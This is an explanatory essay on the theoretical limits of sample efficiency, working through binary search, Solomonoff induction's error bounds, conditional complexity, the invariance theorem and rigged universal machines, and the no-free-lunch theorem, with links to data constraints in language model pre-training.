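# Solomonoff induction, minimum description length and Bayes-optimal learners as limits on sample efficiency

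## What it means to ask for the fewest examples a learner could need

Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given performance. A learner here is any procedure that uses examples to make predictions about new cases, whether a person, a statistical formula or a neural network. Two learners can make very different predictions from the same hundred examples, so it makes sense to ask what the best possible use of those examples would be, and how few would be enough for a learner that wasted nothing.

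Much of the theory is based on three ideals. Solomonoff induction, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Ray Solomonoff, predicts by averaging over all computer programs that could have produced the data, giving shorter programs more weight. Minimum description length (MDL) is the principle of choosing the hypothesis that gives the shortest total description of hypothesis and data. The Bayes-optimal learner has the lowest possible expected loss on tasks drawn from a given distribution. All three definitions cover what to conclude from data without considering how long the calculation takes. Sample efficiency is therefore different from compute efficiency, which is how little calculation a learner needs, and a learner can be very good at one and very bad at the other.

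### Hypotheses, priors and losses

An example is often an input paired with its correct label, such as an email labeled "spam". For a learner that predicts sequences, such as a language model, each next symbol is an example. A hypothesis is a possible explanation of how the labels or symbols arise. A prior is the set of weights a learner gives its hypotheses before seeing data, and these weights sum to one.

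Bayes' rule fixes how those weights change. Each observation multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability which that hypothesis gave to the observation, and the learner then rescales the weights so that they add up to one again:

new weight of h = (old weight of h × probability of the observation under h) ÷ (sum of the same product over all hypotheses)

A Bayesian mixture predicts by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses according to their current weights. If a hypothesis ruled out an observation that then occurs, its weight falls to zero. Learners that use no explicit prior still need a substitute for one. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates the "no free lunch" lesson of machine learning theory that every learning algorithm carries restrictive assumptions, which help it in some circumstances and make it fail in others.

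The theory mostly scores predictions with log loss, which is minus log2 of the probability that the predictor gave to what then happened. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/4 gives a loss of two. Regret is the learner's loss minus the loss of a predictor that used the true probabilities from the start. The distinction between loss and regret matters when the data are noisy. No predictor can expect to lose less than one bit per toss on a fair coin, so a learner that loses exactly one bit per toss has no regret.

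The value of a good prior can be measured in bits. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained one small transformer (the kind of neural network behind current language models) on coins that came up heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins of every possible bias. They then tested both on coins of the first kind. Over 256 predictions, the total loss of the network trained on only two biases was 2.293 bits lower, close to the 2.290 bits given by the Bayesian calculation.

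Sample complexity is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy on a stated class of tasks. For tasks with yes/no labels, Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, define it as

n(ε, δ) = min { n : inf_A sup_μ sup_f P(error ≥ ε) ≤ δ }

Here A is a learning strategy, μ is the distribution from which inputs are drawn, and f is the true hypothesis. The error is the share of inputs on which the learner's final answer disagrees with f. n is the smallest number of examples with which the best strategy can keep the chance of a large error below δ, even for the hardest f and μ. It is defined for a class of tasks, and a class with only one member needs no examples because the learner can output that member without seeing any data.

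### Ten answers for 1,024 rules

Suppose a line of 1,023 points has a cut somewhere along it, with points to the right of the cut labeled "yes" and points to the left labeled "no". The cut can fall in 1,024 places, counting the two ends, so there are 1,024 possible rules, and one is chosen uniformly at random. The learner may pick any point and be told its label.

The learner first asks about the middle point. Either answer leaves 512 rules. Asking about the middle of the remaining stretch leaves 256, and repeating this leaves one rule after the tenth answer. Learning theorists call the set of remaining rules the version space, and this way of halving it is binary search. The method doesn't require the points to lie on a line. *Generalized Binary Search For Split-Neighborly Problems* (2018) studies the general version and identifies problems where the number of questions still grows only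 with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses.

No learner can be sure of the rule after nine answers. Nine yes/no answers can come out in only 2⁹ = 512 ways, so at least two of the 1,024 rules must produce the same answers. A learner that stops at nine and guesses will be right at most half the time. A scheme that sometimes finishes early still needs at least ten answers on average over all 1,024 rules. These limits hold however the learner reasons and however fast it computes.

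The same count can be expressed in bits of information. A yes/no answer supplies one bit when both answers were equally likely beforehand, and each answer supplies at most one bit. Singling out one of 1,024 equally likely rules takes log2 1,024 = 10 bits. The average number of bits that data reveal about an unknown quantity is their mutual information with it. The total log loss is also ten bits for a Bayesian mixture with equal weights on the rules. The mixture gives each answer in the binary search a probability of 1/2, so it loses one bit on each of the ten answers and nothing after that.

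The number of examples a learner needs depends on which questions it can ask. Wang and Dughmi also consider rules that label exactly one point "yes". With 1,024 points there are again 1,024 rules and ten bits to find, but the answer to a question about any single point is almost certainly "no", which removes just one rule. The first answer provides about a hundredth of a bit on average, and in the worst case the learner needs 1,023 answers. The mixture's total log loss by the end is still exactly ten bits, because it depends only on the initial weight of the surviving rule. A learner can therefore have a small total loss and still need a very large number of examples, which matters when reading the theorems about Solomonoff induction.

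The number of examples also depends on whether the learner can choose them. If points on the line are instead drawn at random, each equally likely, the learner can be certain where the cut is only after seeing the nearest point on each side of it, which takes about 1,500 examples on average instead of ten. According to Wang and Dughmi, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to place a cut to within ε, while a learner that chooses its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε). A language model trained on text that others have selected is closer to the passive case.

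### Three meanings of "limit"

People use the word "limit" for three kinds of result about learning, and they have quite different consequences for how good software could become.

A guarantee for one ideal learner is a ceiling on that learner's own losses. Sterkenburg gives a short proof of the standard one. Suppose a Bayesian mixture gives hypothesis i the prior weight w(i), and hypothesis i gives the data x the probability μᵢ(x). The mixture's probability for x is a sum of such terms over all hypotheses, none of them negative, so it is at least w(i)μᵢ(x). Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives

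loss of the mixture − loss of hypothesis i ≤ −log2 w(i)

For 1,024 equally weighted rules, the right-hand side is ten bits, whichever rule is true and however much data there is. But a learner whose prior happened to favour the true rule would lose less, and the inequality does not restrict that learner.

A lower bound applies to every learner, and only a lower bound could show that a program has no room left to improve. The argument about nine answers gives such a bound, but it holds only under its assumptions. The average number of questions could drop if the rules were not equally likely, and a teacher who could name the rule would convey all ten bits in a single example.

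Feder and Urbanke could measure the gap between a real learner and an ideal one because they generated their data from random sources and knew the prior exactly. They call the Bayes-optimal predictor for that prior "informed Bayes". When the sources come from the prior, no predictor that sees the same symbols has a lower expected log loss. In one test, each sequence used 16 symbols that stood for hidden pairs, under a code that changed from sequence to sequence. After 1,024 symbols, informed Bayes had a regret of 0.0378 bits per symbol. Two-layer transformers had regrets of 0.143 and 0.134 in two runs, while eight-layer ones with more training had regrets of 0.0402 and 0.0397.

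That is very close to ideal, but the figure covers only what a trained network does within a new sequence, and excludes the many training sequences it learned the skill from. Researchers also can't repeat the measurement directly on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the distribution that human writing comes from.

### Why people ask this about AI

Text is running short relative to computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year, while the computation used for pre-training (the stage in which a language model learns to predict a large body of text) grows fourfold. In a discussion of how OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, excerpted in Glenn K. Lockwood's *GPT-4.5*, staff described the company as "much more data bound" than it had been up to GPT-4. One speaker also called Solomonoff induction the ideal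 form of intelligence and described pre-training as a way of approximating it.

People learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that a model is trained on, which suggests that today's models waste most of their data. If so, better software could substitute for missing data, and perhaps for computation too. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* accepts that models are extremely wasteful but argues that they can still be very profitable, because a company can collect data for common tasks and spread the cost of training over billions of sessions. This is harder for work that keeps producing unfamiliar problems. For that work, according to the essay, the companies plan to automate AI research first and leave the sample efficiency problem to the automated researchers.

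How much those researchers could achieve depends on how far software is from its limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates the gap at 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of training efficiency, counted from the point where AI can fully automate AI research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate about 13 in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they call a rough research note. Both estimates start from the human brain and multiply by guesses about how much one could improve on it. Neither uses theorems about ideal learners, and both estimate savings in computation rather than in examples.

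### Fewer examples, more computation

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses U for the number of unique tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads) and N_E for the number of passes over them, so the model processes D = U × N_E tokens in all. Sample efficiency concerns U, while the computation required grows with D and the size of the model.

With U fixed, the simplest way to use more computation is to read the same text again, but this soon stops helping. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, after which the gains fall off rapidly. To look for better uses of the computation, Kim and his co-authors fixed the data at 200 million tokens. They found that ordinary training eventually got worse with more passes or larger networks, because the networks fitted accidents of their particular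 text. A penalty on large weights, up to 30 times stronger than usual, prevented this. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained networks improved results further. Extrapolating to unlimited computation, Kim and colleagues estimated that the ordinary recipe would need 5.17 times as much data to do as well.

One of the tuned networks had 300 million parameters and made 16 passes over the text, which took roughly 480 times as much arithmetic as the usual rule for saving computation would require. That rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, would pair 200 million tokens with a 10-million-parameter network and a single pass. The figure of 480 is for one network, and averaging several takes more arithmetic still.

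*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the pattern will hold more widely, and that most plausible ways to match human sample efficiency would take more total computation than frontier systems use now. Binary search is an exception. It needs far fewer examples than random sampling and hardly any calculation, because the learner knows from the start that the rule is a single threshold. When a learner has no such knowledge and must consider every possibility, the computation required can grow without bound. A commenter on the post points out that Solomonoff induction needs a great deal of data only when its target is enormously complex, but it needs infinite computation.

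## Solomonoff induction and its bound on prediction error

The bound of −log2 w(i) bits on a Bayesian mixture's extra loss does not specify which hypotheses to include or how to weight them. In 1964, Solomonoff used computer programs as the hypotheses and halved a program's weight for each extra bit of length. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020), he proposed four equivalent versions of the method and tried them on tosses of a biased coin, on sequences with constraints on their symbols, and on a phrase structure grammar. He did not publish a bound on the method's errors until 1978. In *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, Marcus Hutter calls that bound the key justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

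### From programs to predictions

Imagine a universal machine, which is a computer that can run every program. It reads its program from a tape of bits and prints a sequence of bits. Now fill the tape at random by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The tape begins with one particular ten-bit program with probability 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and with one particular 20-bit program about once in a million tries. Solomonoff's M(x) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the sequence x:

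M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p) over all minimal programs p whose output begins with x

A program is minimal if removing its last bit would stop it from printing x. Without this condition, the sum would repeatedly count the same program with unread bits added to its end.

In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) reach the same formula from a prior that seems not to favor short programs. They treat all programs of the same large length L as equally likely. A ten-bit program can be padded to L bits in 2^(L−10) ways, so its padded copies make up 2⁻¹⁰ of the total. Rathmanner and Hutter take this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. However, the justification is relative to the choice of machine, which determines which programs are short.

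A program can also compute probabilities instead of printing a definite sequence. A source is any rule that gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and the Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) of a source μ is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A Bayesian mixture over all computable sources, with weight 2^(−K(μ)) on each, agrees with M up to a constant factor. The mixture also includes some defective sources, whose probabilities add up to less than one. The weights sum to at most one because the programs that define K are self-delimiting, meaning that no program is the beginning of another.

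To predict, the learner compares the two ways in which the sequence could go on:

probability that the next bit is 1, given x = M(x1) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1))

Programs whose output contradicts x no longer contribute. Some programs print x and then nothing more, so M(x0) and M(x1) add up to less than M(x). Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities that add up to 1.

As an example, suppose only three programs on some machine print a sequence beginning with 0. A three-bit program prints 000000…, a five-bit program prints 010101…, and a six-bit program prints 010010…. Their weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64, and the remaining weight belongs to programs whose output begins with 1. If the true sequence is 010101…, the predictions are as follows.

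| Next symbol | Matching weight before and after | Probability given to the symbol | Shortfall from 1 | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64/64, then 11/64 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 2.541 |
| 1 | 11/64, then 3/64 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 1.874 |
| 0 | 3/64, then 3/64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3/64, then 2/64 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.585 |
| Total | | | 1.89 | 5.000 |

After the fourth symbol only the true program remains, so the learner incurs no further loss. The intermediate weights cancel, so the total log loss is log₂(64/11 × 11/3 × 3/2) = log₂ 32 = 5 bits, which is exactly the length of the true program. On a real universal machine many other programs print the same sequence, which can only make the total smaller.

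### Why the total loss stays within K bits

The general proof has the same structure. Let μ be any computable source. The random tape begins with the shortest program for μ with probability 2^(−K(μ)). The machine can then use the random bits that follow to draw a sequence from μ. This is one of the ways in which the output could come to begin with x, so for every x

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(μ)) × μ(x)

Hutter credits this property, which he calls universality, to a 1970 paper by A. K. Zvonkin and Leonid Levin. Strictly, the program also needs a fixed number of bits that make the machine run in this way. The bounds below therefore hold up to a constant that depends on the choice of machine.

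The probabilities that a predictor gives to successive symbols multiply to the probability of the whole sequence, so its total log loss on x is minus log2 of that product. Taking logarithms, as for any Bayesian mixture, then gives

regret on x = log2 (μ(x) ÷ M(x)) ≤ K(μ)

This holds for each individual sequence, at every length, and requires no averaging.

Getting from log loss to errors in the probabilities themselves takes one more inequality. Suppose that at some point the true probability of a 1 is y and the learner's probability is z. The expected regret of this one prediction, measured with natural logarithms, is

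D = y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z))

and D is never less than 2(y − z)². To check this, hold y fixed and differentiate D − 2(y − z)² with respect to z. The result is (z − y) × (1/(z(1 − z)) − 4). Since z(1 − z) never exceeds 1/4, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore falls until z reaches y, where it equals zero, and rises after that. Adding up all the predictions and averaging over the sequences that μ might produce gives Solomonoff's bound:

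expected sum of 2(y − z)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The factor ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits to natural logarithms. The left side sums the squared gap over both symbols, 0 and 1. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) count the gap for only one symbol, so their version of the theorem has half the constant. In *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*, Hutter extends the proof to any finite alphabet by dividing the symbols into two groups and applying the two-symbol inequality.

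If the shortest program for the source is 1,000 bits long, the squared gaps between the predicted and true probabilities of one symbol add up to less than 347 on average. Fewer than 34,700 predictions can have an expected squared gap of 0.01 or more, equivalent to an error of ten percentage points. This holds even if the sequence never ends, so the gaps must shrink toward zero.

The only assumption about the source is that some program can compute it. Hutter argues that this is a very weak assumption, because all valid physical theories are computable in this sense, but it is still needed. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a sequence that always continues with the symbol to which a given predictor assigns lower probability, so the predictor's best guess is wrong every time. When the predictor is Solomonoff's, no program can print this sequence, since a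 program of any finite length would contradict the bound. Leike also shows that the average error of M still goes to zero for a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. No finite program computes this source exactly, but computable biases can come arbitrarily close to it.

### Three ways to count errors on a 1,000-bit sequence

When the source allows only one sequence, there is nothing to average over and the mathematics is simpler. Let p be the probability that the learner gave to the symbol that then came. The shortfall 1 − p is never more than −ln p, because the logarithm's curve lies below the straight line that touches it at p = 1. Summing over the whole sequence gives

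sum of shortfalls ≤ −ln M(x) ≤ K ln 2

For a sequence whose shortest program has 1,000 bits, the shortfalls add up to at most about 693. In the small example above, the limit is 5 × 0.693 = 3.47 and the sum is 1.89.

Other bounds, of K mistakes and about 1.4 K mistakes, appear in Leike's thesis. They are compatible with the figure of 693 because they bound different quantities or bound the same quantity less tightly.

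A learner that guesses at random using its own probabilities has a chance of a mistake at each step equal to the shortfall, so it makes at most 693 mistakes on average. A learner that always names the likelier symbol is wrong only when it gave the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. Each mistake therefore adds at least one bit of log loss, and since the total loss is at most 1,000 bits, this learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes. In the example, it would get the first two symbols wrong, and the limit is five. The figure of 1.4 K comes from a more general inequality that also covers noisy sources. It also follows here because each mistake means a shortfall of at least 1/2, which allows at most 2 × 693 = 1,386 mistakes, but the log-loss argument gives a tighter limit for this learner.

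Ties show why guessing at random has a smaller upper limit on errors. If the learner gives both symbols a probability of 1/2 for 1,000 steps, random guesses are wrong about half the time, while a rule for breaking ties could be wrong every time.

In *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) consider K mistakes the best one can expect for sequences of bits, since each symbol gives the learner at most one bit of information about its source. The bound is also of little use until the data are longer than the program. A learner that always assigned probability 1/2 to each symbol would lose exactly n bits on n symbols, so a bound of K bits is an improvement only when n is larger than K. For a source whose shortest program is billions of bits long, the theorem guarantees nothing useful about the first million symbols.

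### How noise raises the number of examples

Let E be the average number of mistakes that a predictor makes on a noisy source when it knows the true probabilities, and let H stand for K ln 2. Hutter proves that Solomonoff's predictor, if it always names the likelier symbol, makes at most

H + √(4EH + H²)

mistakes more than that. The excess grows with the square root of E, so as a share of all mistakes it shrinks to nothing.

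Hutter gives one of the few worked examples that calculate how many observations a predictor needs. In a game with two dice, one die has four black faces and two white ones, and the other has two black and four white. A dealer chooses between them in each round by some fixed rule. The player pays $3 to guess the color and receives $5 for a correct guess, so the game is profitable if fewer than 40% of guesses are wrong. A player who knew the dealer's rule would be wrong a third of the time. The bound guarantees Solomonoff's predictor an expected profit after about 229 rounds for each bit in the shortest description of the rule. Hutter attributes this large number to the noise in the dice, which hides the rule.

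Much of that factor comes from the method of proof. For sources whose probabilities always stay at least ε away from 1/2, Leike gives a sharper bound of H/ε on the excess. With these dice ε is 1/6, so the excess is at most 6H, and the learner is guaranteed to profit on average after about 62 rounds per bit of the dealer's rule. For a 1,000-bit rule, that is at most 62,000 rounds instead of 229,000. Both figures are upper bounds for the same learner, and the true number may be lower still, so they are poor estimates of how many examples it needs.

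### A few errors, but no date for the last one

For the dice, a bound on errors gave the number of examples needed because the target was an average over many rounds. It doesn't give that number when the target is to be right from some point on. For example, a sequence of zeros could change to ones after 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, far more than any data set could contain. Because 10¹⁰⁰ has a short description, a short program can generate the whole sequence. Suppose this program has 60 bits and a program that prints zeros forever has 20.

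Both programs predict each of the first 10¹⁰⁰ symbols correctly, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights at 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. When the change comes, the learner has given it a tiny probability and loses something like 40 bits at once. Its total loss stays within the 60-bit bound, and it makes no more than 60 mistakes. A learner with another prior might lose less at the change, but no learner could use the earlier symbols to tell the programs apart, because both programs predict the same ones. Chernov and colleagues prove that if the change comes after n zeros, the loss at that moment is at least K(n) bits, up to an additive constant.

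Rathmanner and Hutter show that after a run of n identical symbols, the learner assigns a probability of roughly 2^(−K(n)) to the next symbol being different. A round number has a shorter description, and so a smaller K(n), than most of its neighbors. The learner therefore assigns a slightly higher probability to a break after 1,000,000 symbols than after 982,093. Both probabilities are very small, and Rathmanner and Hutter add that a person who had lost count would average over many values of n, which would smooth out the peaks at round numbers.

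Leike describes the convergence as fast, because the total number of errors is small, but also slow, because the learner's confidence approaches certainty more slowly than any computable function. This happens because there are always larger numbers with very short descriptions, and at each of them the gap between confidence and certainty widens again. For simpler classes of sources, one can estimate the error on the nth prediction. If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, for example, the error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Chernov and colleagues note that the mixture over all programs is too general for useful statements of this kind.

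The bound also assumes that the learner sees every symbol after predicting it. Chernov and colleagues consider a learner that must guess a picture and is told only whether each guess is right. It may have to try every possible picture, which takes about 2^K attempts instead of K. The same difficulty arises with the rules that label a single point "yes", where getting ten bits of information took up to 1,023 answers.

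A related problem arises when only some of the symbols matter. Suppose a sequence alternates between films and labels marking whether each film is in color. Telling the two kinds of film apart is easy, but K for the sequence includes the complexity of whatever produces the films, which might be enormous. Bauwens and Kuznetsov remark that it isn't clear what a realistic distribution over films would be, so they bound the error on the labels alone. They prove that if a program of k bits computes the labels within a fixed time limit, the squared shortfalls on the labels add up to at most a constant times k³ log⁴ k, whatever the inputs are. This is much larger than k, but far smaller than their bound for arbitrary patterns in a sequence, which grows exponentially with k.

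The plain sum of shortfalls, which stayed below 693 earlier, has no such ceiling. For infinitely many N, there are lists of N inputs on which the sum is at least proportional to log N/(log log N)², even when the correct label is always 0. This lower bound grows extremely slowly. The sum can grow because hypotheses about the whole sequence also gain weight by predicting the inputs well, so a hypothesis with a wrong rule for the labels can gain weight if it happens to predict the inputs well. A variant called online algorithmic probability takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov note that it keeps the plain sum below a constant. So a learner with a good guarantee for complete sequences isn't necessarily the best one for learning from labeled examples.

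### How past data reduce the errors still to come

All the bounds so far start from the first symbol, when the learner has seen nothing. Chernov and colleagues ask what remains to be lost after it has already seen a sequence x of length l. Their answer uses conditional complexity. K(μ|x) is the length of the shortest program that computes μ when the program can read x as an input. If x contains a full description of the source, K(μ|x) is close to zero, however complicated the source is. Their first theorem is that, up to a constant,

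regret from now on ≤ K(μ|x) + K(l)

The proof works because the mixture M includes every predictor that a program can compute or approximate from below. One of these imitates M for the first l symbols, x, and then restarts with weight 2^(−K(ν|x)) on each source ν. A program needs little more than the number l to describe this predictor, so its weight in M is about 2^(−K(l)). After restarting, it loses at most K(μ|x) bits more than the true source μ does. M loses at most about K(l) bits more than this predictor, and because the two assign x the same probability, that bound also holds for the symbols after x alone.

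The main illustration is a sequence that repeats one picture forever, with the whole picture counted as one symbol. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels with 24 bits of color per pixel has about 6.3 million bits. If it has no internal regularity, the original bound allows a total error of about 4.4 million. Real photographs have shorter descriptions, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100, but the bound is still far too high, since anyone who had seen the same picture a few times would expect it again. After one picture, K(μ|x) and K(1) are both small constants, so the new bound allows the same learner only a constant amount of further error.

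Suppose instead that the first l symbols spell out a program for the digits of π, followed by the digits themselves. If the program has no shorter description, the original bound on errors is about l. The conditional bound for everything after the program is K(l), which is at most about 2 log2 l. Chernov and colleagues also derive a better bound on the total error by allowing the maximum error of 2 for each symbol before some moment l, applying the conditional bound to the rest, and choosing the l that minimizes the sum.

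The number of examples a learner needs for a new task therefore depends on what it has seen before. Rathmanner and Hutter make the same point with an urn of black and white balls. After drawing ten black balls, someone can treat the next draw as the eleventh of one experiment or as the first of a new one with a prior that favors black, and the predictions are the same. Two copies of the same ideal learner with different histories could reason equally well but differ by millions of bits in what they still have to learn about the same source.

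The sequence that changes from zeros to ones shows why the term K(l) is needed. Suppose the learner has seen l zeros and the ones are about to start. A program given those zeros as its input x can count them, so it needs only the instruction "change now" to describe the source μ, and K(μ|x) is a small constant. The learner still loses about K(l) bits on the next symbol, because when it predicts one symbol after another, the current length of x isn't evidence that a change is about to happen.

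Chernov and colleagues therefore define a stricter conditional complexity. A program may use the past only if it would give the same answer for every possible continuation of that past, so it cannot exploit where the past happens to end. This lets them replace K(l) with a term that depends on how typical x is of the source. In one example, a block of n zeros and a single one repeats forever, and the learner has seen one block. The first theorem bounds further regret by K(n) bits, and the second by only K(K(n)). If n is a patternless number near a trillion, K(n) is 40 bits or somewhat more, while the number 40 can be described in only a few bits.

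Some allowance for untypical data is still needed, because Solomonoff's total is an average over every sequence the source might have produced. A fair coin could by chance come up heads a million times in a row. The learner would by then be almost certain of another head, although the true probability is still 1/2, and its expected regret on the next toss could exceed K(μ), which is tiny for a fair coin. Such runs hardly affect the average because they almost never occur.

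## How the choice of language and prior changes the number

The K ln 2 bound on Solomonoff's errors has a numerical value only after someone chooses a universal machine, and that choice also fixes the learner's prior. People usually respond to this dependence by citing the invariance theorem, which limits how much K can differ between two machines.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines. Since U can imitate every machine, some string of bits t makes U behave like V from then on. If U reads t followed by any program p, it prints whatever V would print for p. Solomonoff's 1964 paper called t the "translation instructions", as Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen recount in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025). Now take the shortest program for an object x on V, which has K_V(x) bits. Putting t in front of it gives a program for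 x on U, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + length of t

Swapping the two machines gives the same inequality in the other direction. The two values of K therefore never differ by more than the length of the longer translator, which does not depend on x.

Kolmogorov guessed in 1965 that reasonable languages would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A difference of hundreds of bits would barely change the complexity of *War and Peace*, but it matters a great deal on a small learning task. In the dice game, the sharper bound guaranteed a profit after about 62 rounds per bit of the dealer's rule. If the rule takes 20 bits in one language and 520 in another, the guarantee begins after about 1,240 rounds in the first and 32,000 in the second. A player with records of 10,000 rounds would have a guarantee only in the first language.

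The constant matters more when a predictor only approximates Solomonoff's. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor that has learned one machine's mixture with an error of η and then predicts sources drawn from another machine's prior. If the two machines differ by up to c bits, the guarantee worsens by on the order of c + 4^c × η. A difference of ten bits multiplies the approximation error by about a million, and 100 bits by about 10⁶⁰.

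### Rigged machines

The examples above use ordinary machines, but a contrived machine can make K almost anything. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives a simple construction. Let s be the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary universal machine almost certainly needs a program of about a million bits to print s. A second machine prints s whenever its program begins with 0, and otherwise drops the first bit and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. This second machine is also universal, but s has a complexity of one bit on it. A Solomonoff predictor for this machine gives s a probability of at least 1/2 in advance, so its total loss over the million symbols is at most one bit. Its loss on any other sequence is at most one bit more than that of a predictor for the ordinary machine.

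The invariance theorem still holds, because the translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the rigged one must contain s, so it is about a million bits long. The translator in the other direction is one bit long.

Rigging the machine can also make every sequence look complex. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if a machine's shortest program is longer than m bits, the theory doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors on any sequence, so it guarantees nothing about the first m symbols.

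Sterkenburg explains why the theorem allows this. As a sequence grows, its complexity per symbol converges to the same value on any two fixed machines. But if the sequence is fixed first, the machines can be chosen so that its two complexities differ by "literally anything". *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) cites an even stronger result: for sequences of any length fixed in advance, a universal predictor can have any probability distribution. Universality alone therefore doesn't determine any of the predictions on a data set of known size.

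A learner that only predicts can recover from a bad prior, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI, an ideal agent, may never recover. AIXI uses a mixture over all computable environments to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. For any fixed policy, such as doing nothing, their "dogmatic prior" puts half of the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. The agent then keeps to the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. A single deviation would refute this environment, but the agent never tries one. While the agent follows the policy, the environment makes the same predictions as the original mixture, so Bayes' rule never reduces the environment's weight.

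If the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets one bit in three right, an AIXI with this prior would do worse than random guessing, however long it ran. This doesn't apply to an agent that maximizes only its next reward, because later penalties don't affect its choices.

### The search for a natural machine

One could try to exclude contrived machines, for example by requiring short translators to and from some reference machine, but Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the reference machine. Judging by their figures, such a test would probably also admit some bad priors. When ε is one in a thousand, the machine behind the dogmatic prior can imitate the ordinary one with about ten extra bits. Translating in the other direction takes little more than descriptions of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, all of which can be short.

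Müller tried to do without a reference machine. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it responds to all further input like some machine, usually a different one. Müller treats this as a step in a random walk among universal machines. Reaching the machine that prints s would take a million particular bits, so the walk should hardly ever visit it. Each machine's natural weight would then be the share of time the walk spends there in the long run.

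Müller shows that no such long-run shares exist by constructing an endless chain of universal machines in which the i-th leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). These probabilities multiply to about 0.29, so a walk that starts on the chain has at least that chance of never returning to its starting machine.

A more general obstacle is that outputs can be relabeled. Suppose someone relabels the outputs of all machines by a computable one-to-one rule, such as swapping zeros and ones. This doesn't change which machines can imitate which others, or how many bits that takes. A method that uses only these relations must therefore give a string and its relabeled version equal weight. Such rules can turn any string into infinitely many others, and infinitely many equal weights have a finite sum only if they are all zero. Some smaller families of machines do have long-run shares, but relabeling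 such a family produces another that could equally be called natural. Müller compares this to describing a box of gas, where one may list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and expects every other attempt to remove the constant to fail for the same reason.

Other approaches have not removed the choice either. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) averages over all universal machines but arrives at the same class of priors as before, and the weights in the average must still be chosen. Bauwens and colleagues prove that, for plain Kolmogorov complexity, a stricter definition of a universal language allows exactly the same complexity functions as the usual one. Some universal machines give every object an even complexity, and others give every object an odd one.

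*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes the usual response to this dependence on the choice of machine, which is to assert only theorems that are true for every universal machine. These include convergence in the long run, but not a claim that some task takes 5,000 examples.

### No free lunch

Even if no language is the right one, a learner has to treat some rules as more likely than others in order to generalize. If it treats all rules as equally likely, it learns nothing about cases it has not seen. For example, there are 16 possible rules for assigning a one-bit label to each two-bit input. After the learner has seen the labels of three of the four inputs, two rules remain. They give opposite labels to the fourth input, so the learner still gives each label a probability of 1/2.

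| Input | Label seen | "Copy the first bit" | "1 only for the input 10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | not seen | 1 | 0 |

The two rules disagree about the last row, so a learner that weights them equally gives each label probability 1/2. Ebtekar and colleagues prove the general case, known as the no-free-lunch theorem, by the same counting. With n inputs, k labels and m examples, k^(n−m) rules fit the examples, and at each unseen input k^(n−m−1) of them give each label. Averaged equally over all rules, every learner therefore gets a fraction (k − 1)/k of the unseen inputs wrong, which is no better than guessing.

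Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, reject giving every rule equal weight. They point out that equal weights make a sky that has been blue for 1,000 years as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Almost all the rules in an equally weighted average also have no pattern. There are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand truth tables with 1,000 rows can be shortened by more than ten bits.

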